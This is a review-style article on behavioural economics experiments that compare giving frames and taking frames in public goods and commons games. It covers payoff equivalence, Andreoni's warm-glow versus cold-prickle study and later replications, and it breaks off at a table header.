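# Giving and taking frames in public goods and commons experiments

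## Two games with the same payoffs

A public good, such as clean air or a charity that serves a whole town, is something that everyone in a group can enjoy and that is hard to withhold from people who did nothing to supply it. Each person therefore has a reason to let others supply it, and if everyone does this, the good runs short. Social scientists call this a social dilemma, in which each member earns more by acting selfishly, but if everyone acts selfishly, they all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

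People can cooperate in a social dilemma by giving or by holding back. Volunteers and donors help provide something that would not otherwise exist, while fishing crews that limit their catch avoid using up something that is already there. Psychologists, following Robyn Dawes, call these give-some and take-some dilemmas. For several decades, they and economists have asked whether people cooperate as readily in one as in the other. A charity and a fishery differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to answer this. In a laboratory, though, an experimenter can build two games that differ only in their starting point and description, so that each combination of choices earns each player the same amount in both games.

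### Giving to an empty pool

These experiments usually use the linear public goods game. Members of a group hold tokens, and each token in a common pool pays every member the same amount. That amount is less than the token is worth to its holder, but the total paid to the group is more than the token is worth to its holder. The game is "linear" because the amount each token pays doesn't depend on how many tokens are in the pool.

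Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, assigned participants at random to groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens. A token that a member keeps is worth one money unit to that member and nothing to anyone else. The experimenters multiply the tokens in the pool by 1.6 and divide the result equally, so each token there pays 0.4 to each of the four, including the person who put it in. This is the Provision game, or giving frame: the tokens start in private accounts, the pool starts empty, and all four members decide at the same time how many tokens, c, to contribute. Each member earns

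own payoff = 20 − c + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

A member who keeps a token earns 1 from it. If she contributes it instead, she gets back 0.4, so she loses 0.6. The other three members gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, so the group gains 0.6 overall. Her loss does not depend on what the others do, because their contributions add the same amount to her earnings whether she gives or keeps. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns her the most whatever the others do. Since the same holds for all four members, the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone) is for nobody to contribute. *Cooperation without punishment* accurately describes the game as a prisoner's dilemma for any number of players.

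The dilemma exists only if the multiplier is between 1 and the group size, which is 4 here. Below 1, pooling would lose money, so nobody would have a reason to want it. Above 4, each contributed token would return more than one token to its contributor, so a perfectly selfish person would contribute everything.

### Taking from a full one

In the Maintenance game, or taking frame, the members start with nothing in their private accounts and 80 tokens already lie in the pool. Each member decides how many tokens, w, to withdraw, up to a limit of 20. A withdrawn token is worth 1 to the person who took it, and a token left in place pays 0.4 to each of the four. Each member earns

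own payoff = w + 0.4 × (80 − sum of all four withdrawals)

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017) prove in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* that this game has the same payoffs as the Provision game. Someone who withdraws w tokens leaves 20 − w of her share in the pool, which is equivalent to contributing c = 20 − w. Substituting this into the Provision formula turns the first part, 20 − c, into w. With four players, the sum of contributions becomes 80 minus the sum of withdrawals, and the result is the Maintenance formula. Withdrawing all 20 tokens is therefore the dominant strategy, just as contributing none was, because each token withdrawn gives the taker 1 and reduces her return from the pool by 0.4.

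Four cases cover the extremes.

| What happens | Choices in Provision | Choices in Maintenance | Payoffs | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | All contribute 20 | All withdraw 0 | 32 each | 128 |
| None cooperates | All contribute 0 | All withdraw 20 | 20 each | 80 |
| One cooperates alone | One contributes 20, three contribute 0 | One withdraws 0, three withdraw 20 | 8 for the cooperator, 28 for each of the others | 92 |
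| One free rides alone | One contributes 0, three contribute 20 | One withdraws 20, three withdraw 0 | 44 for the free rider, 24 for each of the others | 116 |

If only one person cooperates, the pool holds 20 tokens and pays everyone 8. She ends with 8, while the others end with 28 because they each kept or took 20. If only one person free rides, the pool holds 60 tokens and pays everyone 24, so he ends with 44, including the 20 he kept or took. Full cooperation lowers a person's payoff from 20 to 8 when nobody else cooperates and from 44 to 32 when everybody else does. The loss is 12 (20 tokens at 0.6 each) whatever the others do, so free riding is the dominant strategy.

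Participants had to work through sums of this kind before they could go on. In one exercise, printed in the discussion-paper version of Gächter and colleagues' 2022 article, they calculated what they would earn by contributing 0, 8 or 15 tokens if the other three contributed 30 in total. The answers are 32, 27.2 and 23. In the matching exercise for the Maintenance condition, the others withdraw 30 in total and the participant withdraws 20, 12 or 5, which gives the same three answers. Each point was worth 20 pence in the laboratory sessions, so each person earned £6.40 from this decision if everyone in the group cooperated and £4.00 if nobody did. These stakes are small, but the gain from not cooperating is a fair share of them.

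The proof does not depend on the number 20. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, Isler, Gächter, Maule and colleagues (2021) ran the same pair of games with 10 tokens for each player in Provision and 40 in the pool in Maintenance.

### Why Maintenance is not a fishery

Cooperation in Maintenance means restraint, as it does on a pasture or a fishing ground, and Gächter and his co-authors encourage the comparison by mentioning common pastures, biodiversity and carbon emissions as problems of maintenance. But the game lacks the rivalry of a common-pool resource in the economist's sense, where what one user takes is no longer there for the others. Each member can withdraw at most 20 tokens, and the pool holds 80, exactly enough for all four members to take their limit. Nobody can take a token that someone else was going to take, so there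 is no reason to hurry. A withdrawal does lower the other members' income by 0.4 each, but so does holding back a token in Provision.

In *The Role of Rivalry*, Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006) argue that the degree of rivalry is the fundamental difference between a public good and a common-pool resource, and complain that researchers often treat the two alike. In an earlier version with the same title, Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004) make the stronger claim that the same game-theoretic structure cannot represent both when rivalry is present. Their experiment used a public good game and a common-pool resource game with quadratic rather than linear payoffs. The two games had the same best outcome for the group but different equilibria, which lay between taking nothing and taking everything.

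That in-between equilibrium means a person can extract more than is in their own interest. Every extra fishing trip thins the stock and lowers the catch on all trips, including the fisher's own, so beyond some number of trips another one loses him money. *Exacerbating the Tragedy of the Commons*, a study of experimental games with fishing communities, treats the Nash equilibrium as the privately efficient level of extraction and examines people who exceed it, hurting themselves as well as their neighbours. This can't happen in Maintenance, because the twentieth token is as profitable to withdraw as the first, so the choice that harms the group most also earns the member the most.

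In both games, free riding is the least cooperative choice the rules allow, so a selfish participant who makes a mistake can only err toward cooperation. Some of what looks like generosity may therefore come from confusion.

Gächter and colleagues deliberately left out rivalry, along with the rules and institutions that surround real resources, to isolate the dilemma itself. This allows a clean comparison of giving with refraining from taking, but it makes the games less like an actual commons. Games with a threshold, or with a resource that runs down as people use it, have different payoffs, so results from the two linear games may not apply to them.

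### Counting cooperation in one unit

Withdrawing 5 tokens is very different from contributing 5, so comparing the two games requires a common measure. The effective contribution is the number of tokens that end up in the pool because of a member's choice, whether contributed in Provision or left in place in Maintenance. A member who withdraws 5 tokens has an effective contribution of 15.

Totals alone, however, are weak evidence of what types of players are in a group. A free rider contributes nothing, or withdraws everything, whatever the others do, while a conditional cooperator's effective contribution rises with what the others contribute. As Gächter and colleagues point out, a conditional cooperator who expects the rest of her group to give nothing also gives nothing, so an observer cannot tell her from a free rider. Unlike a free rider, though, she would give more if she expected the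 others to.

Experimenters tell such people apart with a form of the strategy method that Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced in 2001. Each participant fills in a table with a row for every possible average choice of the other three members, from 0 to 20, and states what she would do in each case. She also makes one unconditional decision. A random draw then picks one member whose table counts, and the unconditional decisions of the other three determine which row applies. Because any row could determine her earnings, a participant has a reason to answer each one honestly.

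In both games, someone who wants to match the others exactly copies the row number. If the others withdraw 15 tokens on average, she withdraws 15, and everyone has effectively contributed 5. Matching costs her 0.6 for every token she effectively contributes, so a completed table shows how much money she would give up to match the others.

Gächter and colleagues classify a participant as a conditional cooperator if the entries in the table rise, or at least never fall, as the others' average rises. They also include people whose entries sometimes fall, as long as the rank correlation with the others' average is positive and significant at the 1 per cent level. Free riders enter zero contributions, or full withdrawals, in every row. Everyone else goes into a residual group, which includes people who contribute the same positive amount regardless and people who match the others up to a point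 and then contribute less. Other researchers don't use categories. *The determinants of trust*, which draws on large representative samples in six OECD countries, measures conditional cooperation by the slope of each person's answers against the others' average. Unlike a category, the slope shows how strongly someone responds.

### What follows if only payoffs matter

A person who cares only about her own money is predicted to free ride in both games, so the frame should make no difference to her. It is less obvious that the frame should make no difference to people who also care about others.

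Take the theory of inequity aversion that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, which Gächter and colleagues work through in an appendix. A person in this theory values her own payoff but subtracts something for every gap between herself and another member. One parameter, α, sets how much she minds being behind, and another, β, how much she minds being ahead:

utility = own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead of her) − β × (average amount by which she is ahead of others)

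Both averages are taken over the other three members, with a zero for anyone who is not ahead of her in the one case or not behind her in the other. Suppose the others all contribute 20. If she contributes nothing, she earns 44 and they earn 24, so her lead is 20 and her utility is 44 − 20β. If she matches them, everyone earns 32 and her utility is 32. She therefore prefers to match when β is greater than 0.6. The same threshold applies whenever the other three all contribute the same amount, since each token she holds back below their level gains her 0.6 and puts her one unit further ahead. She does not want to contribute more than they do, because that lowers her earnings and leaves her behind.

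So the theory can account for conditional cooperation, but it cannot explain why there would be more of it in one game than in the other. The payoffs, the gaps between them and the threshold of 0.6 are the same in Maintenance, because the theory's only inputs are people's final earnings. Gächter and colleagues note that there is no psychological reason in its assumptions for β to be larger when people give than when they take. If β were simply assumed to shift in this way, the theory could fit any difference between the games.

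Reciprocity theories also take beliefs into account. They assume that people repay kindness with kindness and judge how kind an act is against a fixed standard, the midpoint between the most and the least the other person could have done for them. With 20 tokens, the midpoint is an effective contribution of 10 in both Provision and Maintenance. Behavior could still differ between the two games in ordinary play if people expected less of one another in one of them. The strategy method removes the effect of these expectations, because each row of the table fixes what the others have done. A difference between the completed tables is therefore evidence against both inequity aversion and standard reciprocity theory, unless the participants misunderstood the payoffs.

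Theories can predict a difference between the two games only if they include something besides payoffs and beliefs about what others contribute, and their predictions differ in direction. People tend to stick with the status quo, which should favour cooperation in Maintenance, where the good already exists and doing nothing preserves it. But giving something up may look more generous than leaving it alone, and so lead others to give more in return.

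### Three things that a frame can change

Experimenters who switch between "giving" and "taking" frames often change several things at once. Cartwright (2016), in *A Comment on Framing Effects in Linear Public Good Games*, separates three dimensions on which the instructions can differ while the payoffs stay the same.

Externality wording is a matter of whether the instructions stress the benefit to others of using the pool or the harm to others of using the private account. In an experiment that James Andreoni published in 1995, some participants read that a token in the group account "yields a return of ½ for each member of the group". Others read that a token in the individual account "will reduce the earnings of the other players by one half cent each". Both statements can be true of a single game. The four-player game above, for instance, also allows this description, in which k stands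 for the tokens a member keeps:

own payoff = 24 + k + 0.4 × c − 0.4 × (tokens the other three keep)

Here each player starts with a guaranteed 24, and each token a player keeps takes 0.4 from each of the others. Full cooperation still pays each player 32, and a lone cooperator ends up with 8.

An experimenter can describe the choice as giving or taking. Martin Dufwenberg, Simon Gächter and Heike Hennig-Schmidt asked one set of participants how many of their 20 Taler (the experiment's currency) they would contribute to a project, and told another set that "Each participant can take up to 20 Taler from the project". Andreoni had people divide their tokens between two accounts, without explicitly calling the choice giving or taking.

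The starting allocation is where the tokens are before anyone chooses. In a Danish experiment, Toke Fosgaard and colleagues opened one set of instructions with "Each group member receives 50 kroner from us" and the other with "Your group begins with a common pool containing 200 kroner". The starting allocation can also be neutral, as in Andreoni's experiment, where the tokens began in a separate investment account that was neither private nor common.

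The dimensions can vary at least partly independently. Robin Cubitt and colleagues described a taking game in terms of benefit, saying that withdrawing one fewer token would raise the group's income from the project by 1.5 guilders. Caleb Cox and Brock Stoddard described another taking game in terms of harm, telling participants that each token moved out of the group account would cost every member three quarters of a token. If contributions differ between a giving game worded as benefit and a taking game worded as harm, the experimenter cannot tell which change was responsible. Cartwright thinks much of the apparent disagreement among published experiments comes from changing both at once.

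Cartwright concedes that sorting real instructions into these categories takes subjective judgement. He places an early version of the Provision and Maintenance pair among the experiments that vary all three dimensions, though he calls the shift in externality wording subtle. His reason is that the Maintenance instructions emphasize tokens moved into the private account. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, however, distinguish their design from experiments that vary the emphasis on benefit or harm. The instructions that Gächter and colleagues print partly support both views. As Cartwright observes, the income formula in Maintenance counts withdrawals. But on the same page participants read that everyone profits equally from whatever any member leaves in the project, which is benefit wording by Cartwright's own definition. The pair is therefore probably closer to a pure change of choice and starting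 allocation than his classification implies, though not quite one.

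## Experiments that stress benefit or harm to others

An experimenter can change how the externality is described and keep everything else the same. Andreoni (1994) did this in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* to explain why two sets of laboratory results differed. In linear public goods games, people typically put about half their tokens into the pool in the first round and still put in 20 to 40 per cent by the tenth, although contributing nothing always pays more. In other experiments where people could also gain at one another's expense, the selfish prediction was roughly right. When Charles Plott ran a market in which every trade did "damage" to all the traders, they basically ignored the damage and traded at the selfish equilibrium within two or three periods. Participants in common-pool resource experiments quickly used up the resource, often even faster than the equilibrium predicted.

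In a public goods game, a person's choice helps the others, whereas in these markets and commons it hurts them. Economists call these side effects positive and negative externalities. In a 1995 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Andreoni asked whether this difference alone could account for some of the gap. Markets and commons differ from public goods games in many other ways, so instead of comparing them directly, he wrote two sets of instructions for a single public goods game.

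### Rewriting a benefit as a harm

In Andreoni's game, each of five people divides 60 tokens between a private account and a pool, which the instructions call the Individual Exchange and the Group Exchange. A token in the private account earns its owner one cent, and a token in the pool earns every member half a cent. If a member puts x tokens in her private account and g in the pool, she earns

payoff = x + ½g + ½ × (tokens the other four put in the pool)

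The other four have 240 tokens between them, so what they put in the pool is 240 minus what they keep. Half of 240 is 120, which gives

payoff = 120 + x + ½g − ½ × (tokens the other four keep)

The benefit wording describes the first formula, and the harm wording describes the second. To make the payoffs equal, Andreoni gave everyone in the harm version 120 cents of "automatic earnings" each round. Without this money, each member of a group that kept everything would lose 60 cents a round. The payment turns that loss into a gain of 60 cents, the same as under the benefit wording. If everyone contributes everything, each member earns 150 cents in both versions. Moving one token into the pool costs the contributor half a cent in both versions and raises the other four members' combined earnings by two cents.

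Under the benefit wording, participants read that tokens in the pool paid everyone and that tokens in the private account affected nobody else. Under the harm wording, they read that keeping all 60 tokens would reduce the earnings of each of the other four by 30 cents, and that their tokens in the pool would not affect the others. The wordings differed in more than emphasis, because someone who took the harm instructions at face value could see contributing as a way to avoid hurting people but not as a way to help them.

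### What the harm wording did to contributions

Andreoni recruited 80 students from intermediate economics classes, in two sessions of 40. He split each session at random between two rooms, one for each wording. Everyone played ten rounds in groups of five, which were reshuffled each round so that nobody could build a reputation. After each round, participants learned the total in the pool and their own earnings, but not what any other individual had done.

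| | Benefit wording | Harm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed, first round | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| Share of tokens contributed, last round | 20.9% | 1.0% |
| Share of tokens contributed, all rounds | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Participants contributing nothing, first round | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Participants contributing nothing, last round | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Participants contributing nothing, all rounds | 34.5% | 63.5% |

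The harm wording roughly halved contributions and nearly doubled free riding, which Andreoni defines as contributing nothing in a given round. In one of the two harm sessions, none of the 20 participants contributed anything in the last round. Andreoni remarks that if experimenters had seen only results like these, cooperation in public goods games might not have seemed such an important puzzle.

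Andreoni compared participants' average contributions over the ten rounds and found the difference significant beyond the 0.1 per cent level. But these averages aren't independent, because participants in the same room interacted repeatedly, and there were only two rooms for each wording. The first round is a cleaner test because nobody had yet seen what anyone else did. In that round, the difference in contributions is still significant, but the difference in the share contributing nothing just misses the 5 per cent level, even on the one-sided test he reports.

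The two sessions also differed in the first round, when the gap between the wordings was 35 percentage points in one session and only 4 in the other, mostly because the benefit group in the session with the smaller gap started unusually low. Over all ten rounds, the benefit group contributed more in both sessions, by 22 and 13 points. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but 80 people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

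### Warm glow and cold prickle

Andreoni distinguishes two reasons for contributing. A pure altruist cares about what other people end up with. Someone moved by "warm glow" enjoys the act of doing good, and Andreoni coins "cold prickle" for the matching discomfort of doing harm. He makes the argument in words, but a small formula may help. Suppose a participant values each cent that others receive at a cents of her own, and gets a glow worth w cents from each token she contributes. Contributing a token costs her half a cent and brings the others two cents, so under the benefit wording she contributes if

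2a + w > ½

Under the harm wording, she contributes if

2a + p > ½

where p is the prickle she would feel from keeping the token. The altruism term, 2a, is the same in both, so altruism alone can't explain why people contribute more under the benefit wording. For that, the glow has to be stronger than the prickle, at least for the people whose choices change. Andreoni concludes that people enjoy doing a good deed more than they enjoy not doing a bad one. He finds this plausible because charities usually advertise the good that a donation will do, and seldom the tragedies that will follow without it.

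Andreoni's results are strong evidence against pure altruism as the explanation, because the payoffs were the same under both wordings. There is less support for his view that the warm glow of benefiting others motivates people more than the cold prickle of harming them. He did not measure how participants felt or what they expected of one another, and the benefit wording may have led them to expect more cooperation. Conditional cooperators would then have contributed more even if the two feelings were equally strong.

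Another possibility is that the harm wording made the selfish choice easier to spot. To check this, Andreoni used a questionnaire after the last round to ask participants which choice would earn them the most in two hypothetical situations. Only one of the 80, in a benefit session, got this wrong. By the end, almost everyone could work out the selfish choice under either wording, so lasting ignorance of it can't explain why the groups were still 20 points apart in the tenth round.

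Participants may have learned the incentives by playing, so the questionnaire can't show what they understood in the first round, when the gap was just as large. It also asked only about a participant's own earnings, so people could answer correctly without noticing how much their tokens were worth to the others. Testing people before they play can itself act as a frame. Cookson (2000) found that participants contributed more after a comprehension task that had them calculate the benefits to the group.

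### Who responds to the wording

Park (2000), in *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, repeated the comparison with people whose value orientations (how much they want for themselves and for others) he had measured. Overall, contributions again differed significantly between the two wordings. The harm wording had its clearest effect on individualistic participants, who mainly want to do well themselves, and a rather insignificant effect on cooperative participants, who want both themselves and others to do well.

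Park's finding fits the formula above, although one might expect people who care about others to mind harming them more. If a person's altruism is strong enough that 2a exceeds ½ on its own, she contributes under either wording. The wording makes a difference only to people whose altruism is weaker than that, presumably including the individualists who contribute at all. The finding doesn't test this explanation, but it suggests that the size of the effect depends on who takes part.

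Kotani, Managi and Tanaka (2008), in *Further investigations of framing effects on cooperative choices*, used Park's method of classifying participants in a game with a threshold. Individualists cooperated 38.0 per cent of the time when the group was producing a good and 27.3 per cent when it was preventing a harm, a drop that matches Park's result. Among cooperative participants, the rate rose from 38.9 to 55.5 per cent, and the overall difference was no longer significant. But there were only 19 cooperative participants, and the statistical tests treated each round as a separate observation, so the reversal needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

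Gender may matter too. Fujimoto and Park (2010), in *Framing Effects and Gender Differences in Voluntary Public Goods Provision Experiments*, found that the wording significantly affected both men and women. Men's and women's contributions did not differ significantly under the benefit wording, but women contributed more than men under the harm wording.

### Experiments that find no difference in averages

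Isaksen, Brekke and Richter (2019), in *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*, found higher contributions under benefit wording in a linear game, as Andreoni had, but other attempts have failed to reproduce this result. In a preliminary paper, *Frames and Games*, Brandts and Schwieren (2004) gave some of their 144 students in Barcelona a version of Andreoni's harm wording. Each student made ten decisions with different payoffs. Average contributions were not significantly different from those under ordinary public goods wording, even in the decision whose payoffs were closest to Andreoni's. More students contributed nothing under the harm wording, as in his experiment, but more also contributed everything, and the two changes cancelled out in the average.

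Cartwright and Ramalingam, in *Framing effects in public good games*, expected to find the effect but did not. They put 188 people into fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. When the tokens started in private accounts, groups contributed an average of 31.3 of their 80 tokens under the benefit wording and 38.5 under the harm wording. This difference was in the opposite direction to Andreoni's and was not statistically significant. They suggest that their long, detailed instructions may have improved understanding and so weakened the gut reactions behind warm glow and cold prickle.

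Their harm wording also differed from Andreoni's. Participants read that each token they held back would reduce each person's earnings from the pool, including their own, by half a token. Andreoni's instructions described keeping tokens as a loss only to other people. Reminding participants that holding back also reduces their own earnings might encourage contributions, which could have offset any effect of mentioning the harm to others.

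The effect may also depend on whether people think of the outcomes as gains or losses. *Outcome valence and externality valence framing in public good dilemmas* (Böhm and Theelen, 2016) reports a repeated public goods game in which cooperation was highest when benefit wording was combined with outcomes framed as negative. Cooperation in that condition was 45 to 63 per cent higher than in the others.

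Benefit wording does raise contributions in several linear games, then, but an experimenter can't count on it.

### The same harm in a market

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in and out of markets*, returned to the mismatch that had prompted Andreoni's experiment. Plott's traders, unlike public goods players, were doing harm and were in a market. Cherry and colleagues varied these two differences separately. In the group setting, four people each decided how many tokens, up to 10, to contribute to a public account. In the market setting, four buyers each decided how many units, up to 10, to buy from an automated seller at one token each.

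In the benefit versions, each token spent returned 0.4 to the spender and 0.4 to each of the other three participants. In the harm versions, it returned 1.6 to the spender and cost each of the others 0.4, so the cooperative choice was to spend nothing. Participants started with 10 tokens in the benefit versions and 16 in the harm versions, which made the payoffs the same in all four games. Each participant ended with 16 tokens if everyone cooperated fully and 10 if nobody did.

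Over 20 periods, cooperation averaged 41.0 per cent in the group setting with a benefit, which is the standard public goods game. It averaged 13.1 per cent in the group setting with a harm, 14.0 per cent in the market with a benefit and 7.0 per cent in the market with a harm. In the last ten periods, only the standard game differed significantly from the others. Switching to either a harm or a market removed most of the cooperation, and doing both removed only a little more, perhaps because cooperation was already so low. Harm can therefore account for part of Andreoni's mismatch, but a market lowers cooperation even when buying helps people.

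Cherry and colleagues describe the drop from 41.0 to 13.1 per cent as consistent with Andreoni's result, but their harm version changed more than his did. Andreoni's participants divided tokens between the same two accounts under both wordings. In Cherry and colleagues' version, acting harmed others, and people cooperated by not acting. The instructions called the harmful act a contribution to a public account, which sounds cooperative, so some participants may have misread what it did. The drop could reflect any of these changes.

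### Why this is not the same as moving the tokens

Andreoni compares his harm wording to a change in where people start. The 120 cents of automatic earnings are exactly what a participant would receive from the pool if the other four had put in everything, so under the harm wording she can picture a full pool that people then take from. But her own 60 tokens start in a neutral account under both wordings, and the decision form requires her to allocate all of them, so she can't cooperate or free ride by leaving her tokens where they are.

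In the Maintenance game, a player can leave tokens where they are. Her behaviour may therefore reflect both status quo bias and the fact that leaving tokens alone is less generous than giving them. Neither factor applies in Andreoni's experiment.

Andreoni distinguished his design from psychologists' give-some and take-some experiments, warning that telling people to "give" or "take" could itself influence them. Some of those experiments also used thresholds or gave participants false feedback about their partners' choices. One early study close to his own found 85 per cent cooperation with a public good and 65 per cent with a public "bad". Of the six others that he knew of, one matched his result, four found no significant effect and one found slightly more cooperation when people were taking.

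Cartwright and Ramalingam varied the wording and the starting allocation separately, and the starting allocation had the larger effect on how many people contributed nothing. When tokens started in private accounts, an average of 28 per cent of group members contributed nothing under the benefit wording and 23 per cent under the harm wording. When they started in the pool and members could withdraw them, the figures were 49 and 48 per cent.

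## Experiments that start with the tokens in the common pool

Researchers have summed up the evidence on giving and taking in opposite ways. In 2004, Brandts and Schwieren noted that Andreoni's result went against most earlier experiments, citing one in which people left more in a commons than they gave to a public good. In 2019, Cartwright and Ramalingam described the reverse as the consensus, with people contributing more when experimenters ask them to give than when they can take, but added that the results were mixed. Experiments support both summaries. Psychologists ran most of the early ones, often with thresholds or resources that grew back, while economists ran most of the later ones, usually with linear games like Provision and Maintenance.

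### More restraint than generosity

Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer published an early example in 1986. Some of their 88 undergraduates decided how much to contribute to a shared resource, and the others decided how much to take from one. Brewer and Kramer also varied group size and whether participants thought of themselves as individuals or as members of a collective. Participants kept more for themselves when they were contributing than when they were taking.

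In *Effects of Framing, Group Size, and the Contribution Mechanism on Cooperation*, Hsu (2003) compared groups of 8 and 32 members. People in large groups kept more than people in small ones in the contributing version, but group size made no difference in the taking version. The possible outcomes were equivalent in the two versions, so money alone can't explain why group size mattered in only one of them.

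This experiment is limited evidence for two reasons. First, if the 88 participants were spread evenly over the eight conditions, each condition had 11 people, too few for even one group of 32, so participants were probably responding in part to group members who did not exist. Second, the task differed from the Maintenance game because the resource grew by between 1 and 10 per cent and could run down over a series of decisions. Someone who takes little from a shrinking pool may be saving it for later, which is not a motive in a linear game where every round starts afresh.

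Brandts and Schwieren tested a change of wording modelled on Brewer's in a linear game without these complications. Some students could "invest" money in a public account or "keep" it in a private one, and others could "keep" it in the public account or "invest" it in the private one. Average contributions were very similar, and about the same number of students contributed nothing under each wording. More students contributed everything under the ordinary public goods wording, so the small difference between the wordings favoured the giving frame.

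A more recent experiment, using a game much closer to Maintenance, did find that people left more in a common pool than they gave to one. In *An exploration of the motivational basis of take-some and give-some games* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2019), Belgian students played eight versions of a commons game and then eight versions of a public goods game, all in groups of four. Each student could take or give up to 20 tokens in half of the versions of each game and up to 40 in the other half, or up to 240 tokens in total per game. The experimenters multiplied the tokens that ended up in the pool by 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3, depending on the version, and divided them equally among the four members. On average, the 178 students in the final sample left 164 of the 240 tokens in the commons (68 per cent) but gave only 125 of the 240 to the public good (52 per cent).

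Leaving exceeded giving in all eight pairs, but the average gap narrowed as the pool became more productive. At a multiplier of 1.5, students left 61 per cent of their tokens and gave 40 per cent. At a multiplier of 3, they left 71 per cent and gave 62 per cent. Giving therefore depended a good deal on the multiplier, while students left most of the tokens in the commons even when the multiplier was low.

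Every student played the commons games first. They learned nothing about one another's choices as they played, so they can't have been reacting to other people's selfishness. But after eight decisions about how much to take, some may have felt that they had done their share, or have become less interested in cooperating. The gap of 16 percentage points combines any such effect with the effect of the frame, and only an experiment that varies the order could separate them.

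Two other studies found no difference. John Fleishman (1988) had people in groups of four or five make up to nine decisions, without telling them how many there would be, and Hsu reports that the frame had no effect. Sell and Son (1997) also found no effect, in groups that stayed together. But when Sell and different colleagues compared the two games across cultures in 2002, people cooperated more in the taking game.

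Fleishman suggested two moral reactions that could explain why the results vary. People might see taking as "ethically improper or exploitative" (quoted by Haesevoets and colleagues) and so take less, which would raise cooperation in a commons. They might also admire giving as altruistic and so give more, which would raise cooperation in a public goods game. Which game produces more cooperation would then depend on which reaction is stronger among the participants.

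Haesevoets and colleagues expected selfish motives to matter more for taking and concern for others to matter more for giving. They measured both with questionnaires a week after the games. Selfish motives correlated with cooperation at −0.27 in the commons games and −0.17 in the public goods games, while concern for others correlated with it at 0.16 and 0.20, respectively. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and the researchers conclude that the motives do not explain much of the difference between the two types of game. In a second experiment, they found a clearer contrast in two-person games, where concern for others was more closely related to giving to a partner than to not taking from one.

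### What people attend to, and what they think is theirs

An experimenter who moves the tokens into the pool usually also changes the question from how many tokens to give to how many to take. *Decision-induced focusing in social dilemmas* (Van Dijk and Wilke, 2000) varied the question within each type of dilemma. In public good dilemmas, people paid more attention to how much everyone would end up with when deciding how much to keep than when deciding how much to give. In resource dilemmas, they paid more attention to this when deciding how much to take than when deciding how much to leave.

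Asking people how much to keep, rather than how much to give, could affect their choices when they start with different amounts. Suppose one member of a group starts with 40 tokens and another with 20. If each gives half, they make the same proportional sacrifice, which may seem fair. If they decide how much to keep instead, it is more obvious that one will have 20 tokens left and the other 10. When everyone starts with the same amount, equal gifts leave people with equal holdings, so it might matter less which question they are asked.

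Still, "give" and "take" are not exact counterparts, because giving, like leaving, concerns what goes to the group, while taking, like keeping, concerns what goes to oneself. If people focus more on final outcomes when they take, some of the difference between Provision and Maintenance could come from the question they are asked and not from where the tokens start. A Maintenance game that asked people how many tokens they would leave could test this.

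People's sense of ownership may matter too. In a 1997 experiment that Hsu describes, the same two psychologists presented the tokens to groups of four either as separate shares or as collective property. People cooperated less with separate shares in the taking version, but the presentation made no difference in the giving version. Someone who thinks of a quarter of the pool as hers gives something up by leaving it there, much as a contributor does. If she thinks the whole pool belongs to the group, she may feel that she has no right to that quarter. The Maintenance game is hard to classify this way, because the pool is common but each member can withdraw exactly a quarter of it.

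Buso, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Testing isomorphic invariance across social dilemma games* that ownership might also discourage people from contributing in a giving game. Their participants made choices in groups of two or three, and all groups of the same size had identical payoff tables. In one version, each participant had 240 tokens and chose how many to invest in a joint project. In the other, participants chose between labelled options, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the instructions did not mention tokens or a project. In a pair, each person earned 432 points if both cooperated fully and 240 if neither did. A lone cooperator earned 216, while the partner earned 456.

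Participants cooperated significantly less when they had tokens to invest, and they also expected less cooperation from others. The usual description of a public goods game can therefore produce less cooperation than another description with the same payoffs. Neither version placed tokens in a common pool, so this isn't a comparison of giving with taking. Buso and colleagues think that people may feel entitled to tokens they already have, or see an investment as a loss. But the two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether ownership was responsible.

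### Less cooperation, or more extremes

Economists have mostly used repeated linear games. Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange (2015) had groups of four play with the same numbers of tokens and the same payoffs as in Provision and Maintenance. The groups stayed together, and members learned the total after each round. Contributions were lower in the taking game.

Taking from a pool may feel like causing a loss, and people often react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Cox (2015), in *Decomposing the effects of negative framing in linear public goods games*, separately compared contributing with taking and gains with losses. People cooperated less when they took rather than contributed, especially men, but framing outcomes as losses did not reduce cooperation. This counts against the idea that people cooperate less when they take merely because they think about losses.

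In a similar repeated game, however, Kent Messer and colleagues (2007) found little difference between starting with the tokens in private accounts and starting with them in the pool. As in Khadjavi and Lange's experiment, groups stayed together and received feedback on the total, so neither feature can explain why the two experiments had different results.

Caleb Cox and Brock Stoddard (2015) tested whether group matching and feedback matter by varying both within one experiment. They recruited 252 students at the University of South Dakota and put them in groups of three for 15 rounds. In the giving game, each student had 80 tokens, and each token in the group account paid 0.75 to every member. In the taking game, the group account started with 540 tokens, the total value of the three members' 240 tokens if they had contributed them all in the giving game. Each member could withdraw up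 to 80, and every token withdrawn reduced the account by 2.25. Some groups stayed together and others changed every round. Some participants learned only the group's total after each round, while others also saw what each of the other two members had done.

In the first round, average cooperation was higher in the taking frame. One of the four comparisons just missed significance at the 5 per cent level, and was further from it on a test less sensitive to extreme values. Over all 15 rounds, taking had no general effect on average cooperation, but it did affect how often people chose the extremes. The odds ratios below compare three conditions with the giving game in which participants saw only the total. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

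| | Contributing nothing, fixed groups | Contributing everything, fixed groups | Contributing nothing, changing groups | Contributing everything, changing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
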